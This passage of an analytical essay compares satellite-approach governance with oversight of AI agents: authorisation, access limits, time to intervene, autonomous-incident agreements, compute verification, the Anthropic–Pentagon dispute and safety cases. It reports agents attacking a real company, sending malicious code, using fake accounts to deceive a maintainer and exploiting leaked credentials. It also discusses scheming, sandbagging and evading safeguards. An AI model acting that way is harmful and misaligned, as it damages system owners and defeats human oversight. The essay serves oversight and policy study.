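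The formula's most serious weakness is that it covers only forbidden acts. An agent that manages a hospital's backups needs permission to delete old ones, and that same permission may let it delete them all. A servicing satellite that already has hold of its client is in a similar position. The agent's owner can narrow the permission, but each restriction makes the agent less useful, just as a commercial debris remover would be less useful without propulsion.

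### Consent becomes authorisation

For satellites, the target owner's consent came closest to proving that a visit was benign. For agents, the equivalent is authorisation from both the user, who must approve the task, and the owner of each computer system, who must approve access to it. Opus 4.7 was instructed to attack a fictional company but had no permission from the real company with the same name. Requiring both authorisations would have stopped it, provided that something other than the agent's own judgement checked who owned the system.

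Judging intent by the owner's consent works less well for AI agents than for satellites, and it fails where owners consent to everyone in advance. Public software projects invite strangers to submit code, so Mythos 5 needed no password to send a maintainer its malicious contribution. It then used fake accounts to try to trick the maintainer into approving the code. Volume is also a problem, because a satellite's owner can consider each proposed visit, but a busy website may receive thousands a minute.

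### Zones become access limits

Keep-out zones around satellites only make an intrusion easy to notice. Access limits on AI agents can be stronger, because a firewall can block network traffic that its owner hasn't approved.

However, a network has no distances for an outsider to measure. Cosmos 2612 had to change its orbital plane to reach ICEYE-X36, and that change was publicly visible five months before it arrived. An agent's approach appears only in logs, which its developer, its user or the target's owner may keep, and the victim may not know to look for it. When one machine leaked its credentials to Mythos 5, the model could immediately enter a company's live database. A certifier who limited an agent to a list of permitted systems would also have to consider which passwords and trusted connections on those systems give access to others.

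### Warning time becomes time to intervene

If an agent needs k more actions to do harm after the first visible warning sign, and each takes a time t, someone who needs a time d to respond can stop it only if

kt > d.

If an agent acts every five seconds and needs twelve more actions to finish, there is one minute left to stop it. A person who takes ten minutes to answer an alert would be too late.

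Ordinary software has already caused great damage in under an hour. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that put faulty code into use in 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, and cost the firm over 460 million dollars.

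An AI agent's owner can use software to hold the agent's action until a person approves it, much as ground controllers could with Orbital Express. That person then has as long as they want to intervene. The owner of a threatened satellite cannot make an approaching satellite wait in this way.

Human attention is the first limit on approving agents' actions. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each acts every five seconds, and 2 per cent of actions need approval. The company would receive about 14,400 requests an hour and, at one minute each, would need 240 reviewers on duty at all times. Barrett and colleagues also warn that reviewers tire of alerts, trust automation too readily and can be misled by persuasive output from the model itself.

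Owners could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or publishing software. This is sensible, but someone has to list those actions in advance, and an agent could still do harm through a series of steps that each look routine.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

A company can impose limits and approvals on its own agents, but a government can't impose them on another government's. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes an approach for that case borrowed directly from the navies. The report considered military ships, aircraft and vehicles that act without people aboard or in direct control.

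Such machines create a new version of the old doubt about intent. If one fires, the other side may not know whether a political leader ordered the shot, a commander misused the machine or the software made a mistake. The machine's owner may also be unable to call it back, since one reason to make a machine autonomous is to let it keep operating without a radio link.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also drew on maritime prize law, which governed warships and privateers (private vessels that governments licensed to raid enemy shipping). Like autonomous craft, these ships had to act for long periods without orders from home. Under the proposed agreement, states would adopt rules for how their autonomous craft behave when they meet other countries' forces. States could also share information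 about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents.

The proposal relies on behaviour because other countries can't see an autonomous drone's code, but they can see whether it keeps its distance or follows a ship. The same reasoning supports rules of conduct for satellites. Both sets of rules have the same limit, since a drone or satellite can obey every rule until its orders change.

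The idea also works only for machines that other countries can observe. An agent inside a computer network has no visible course or speed, and its owner can deny that it exists, so the agreement would be impractical for cyber operations.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that would hurt any state that broke them. Each state could announce, for example, that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired upon. If every state did so, none would have a reason to fire first. But a malfunction could still set off an exchange of fire, and neither side would initially know whether the first shot was deliberate.

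History gives some reasons for caution about rules of conduct. Submarines in the First World War couldn't follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so governments abandoned the rules. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

Horowitz and Scharre also discuss markings that would show how much autonomy a craft has. A fighter pilot can prove that the plane is armed by tipping a wing to show the missiles under it. A light that means "a person is in control" proves much less, because the owner can switch it on regardless of what the software is doing.

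Interest in the proposed agreement has continued. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible, and a workshop that followed. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then examined similar measures for uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still presents the agreement as an option for states. A War on the Rocks article reports from scenario exercises that such measures may not work during a full-blown crisis. This fits the satellite record, where promises are weakest in wartime.

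### Checking an agreement about AI

Arms inspectors have sometimes been able to use a measurement instead of judging purpose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used a neutron detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25. The paper adds that AI has no comparable method for detecting potentially harmful outcomes before they occur.

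Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore measure something else, mainly the use of computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors would first check that the declared uses of large groups of AI chips follow the rules, then look for undeclared ones. The study describes six largely independent ways to do this:

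1. security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips were doing;
2. devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
3. sensors that measure power use and similar physical signs;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. ordinary intelligence work.

States could begin the last three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheater could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

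Simpler inspections could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such visits can often substitute for technical tools that aren't ready. Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a data centre on the seabed. Inspections of declared debris removers would likewise miss any that were undeclared.

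None of these methods would verify an agent's purpose. Baker and colleagues say that a technical rule may not achieve its political aim even if states comply with it perfectly. A state could prove that it had trained a model within the limit on computing power, and the model could still have a harmful goal.

If the methods can show which model a data centre is running, a government can test the same model, and the results will apply to every identical copy. Satellite inspectors never had this advantage, because examining one satellite before launch would tell them much less about the next one. But the same weights can behave differently with new instructions or tools, so proving which model is running would verify only part of the agent.

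Verification also depends on the size of the operation. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for months, which is enough to monitor the training and mass deployment of advanced models. A state could run a few copies of a finished agent against a foreign network with far less computing power. Verification is therefore more promising for rules about building powerful models than for rules about what a single agent does.

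Secrecy could be a greater or smaller obstacle than it was for satellites. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have stolen the whole product, which is worse than learning the shape of a satellite's antenna. But Baker and colleagues propose devices that would analyse the data confidentially and report only whether a state was complying. If both sides trusted such devices, a state could safely accept much more inspection, which would ease the conflict Coe and Vaynman described. Nobody has yet tested these devices against a government that is trying to cheat.

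Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. The misreading of Iraq's obstruction shows the risk of relying too heavily on that presumption. Another option they offer, treating the refusal itself as a breach of procedure, would avoid the mistaken inference.

### When the developer is the risk

A satellite's manufacturer usually has little control over the satellite after delivery, whereas an AI developer shapes every new version of a model that its customers already use. In 2026 the Pentagon treated that continuing influence as a security risk in itself.

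Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. They also said an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation had made them doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

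In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version.

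So the court did roughly what the satellite argument recommends, and judged capability and control without judging motive. But every developer who trains new versions can change what its model will refuse to do. During the hearing in May, one judge summed up the Pentagon's remaining concern as "The model is unpredictable", and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that this opacity isn't unique to Anthropic. A buyer can't use a test that every supplier fails to decide which one to exclude. An American delegate's old remark that any object in orbit could be a weapon had the same problem. The Pentagon instead singled out Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

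Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* made the opposing case that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". That is true, since a commander whose software refuses an order has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive. But a buyer can plan around a limit only if the supplier has disclosed it.

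The litigation continues. In August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation, made under a narrower law, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Gellis and Masnick (2026) quote that part of the ruling in *supply chain risk*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

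The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was mainly about limits that Anthropic had openly chosen. Perfect proof that Claude pursued only its stated goals would not have settled it, because the two disagreed about who should set those goals.

### Safety cases

Industries whose products can kill people have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the method's origins in those industries and criticises how AI developers have adapted it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the three main kinds of argument used in safety cases for advanced AI: inability, control and alignment. The satellite counterparts in the table are an inference.

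| Argument | What the developer must show | Nearest satellite counterpart | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't do serious harm if it tried | A debris remover without the fuel to reach other satellites | A more capable version or better tools |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | An approach corridor with outside tracking | A safeguard that the model can get round |
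| Alignment | The model wouldn't try | Proof of the operator's intent | A goal that the tests missed |

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* supports an earlier proposal to assume the model is misaligned and make no alignment argument. A government is similarly cautious when it plans for the possibility that a satellite is hostile.

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled people and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one of these abilities.

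Barrett and colleagues reviewed this argument and praised its clarity, but rejected its first step because accidents such as Knight Capital's had caused severe harm without any stealth. Another example was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. These accidents show that harm can pass through an ordinary channel faster than ordinary oversight can stop it, so a model that is bad at hiding isn't necessarily safe. They don't show how likely scheming is.

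The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

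An argument that an AI agent is safe because it is unable to do harm also won't hold for long, because developers are working to make their models more capable. A debris-removal satellite's fuel tank, by contrast, stays the same size after launch. Some of the abilities that would invalidate DeepMind's argument, such as situational awareness, also make a model more useful to customers.

### What an outside certifier would need to see

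The gaps that Barrett and colleagues found, together with the satellite record, suggest what a certifier should ask for.

1. *A precise claim.* DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above a billion dollars or at least 100 deaths in a single incident.
2. *The whole agent.* The certifier needs the exact version of the model, along with its tools, memory, instructions and safeguards. A test of the model alone may not apply to the agent.
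3. *Its surroundings.* DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
4. *Attempts to break the limits.* By analogy with a satellite's keep-out zone, the certifier should know how often the safeguards catch planted violations, how long they take, and whether anyone can intervene in that time.
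5. *Evidence from inside the company.* Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, internal records and staff. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement.
6. *Conditions for expiry.* The certificate should state which changes would make it invalid, such as a new version of the model or access to a new system.

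Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what a company says. Auditors can't yet reach the two highest levels. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but a company that hid nothing could still be wrong about its agent's goal.

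Time is a more practical obstacle. The review of DeepMind's argument took three months of part-time work and covered only the first round of what might be a longer exchange. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Without safeguards against this, a certificate for an AI agent could be out of date before it was issued. Brundage and colleagues recommend slower, deeper reviews of how a company makes decisions, new checks after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between.
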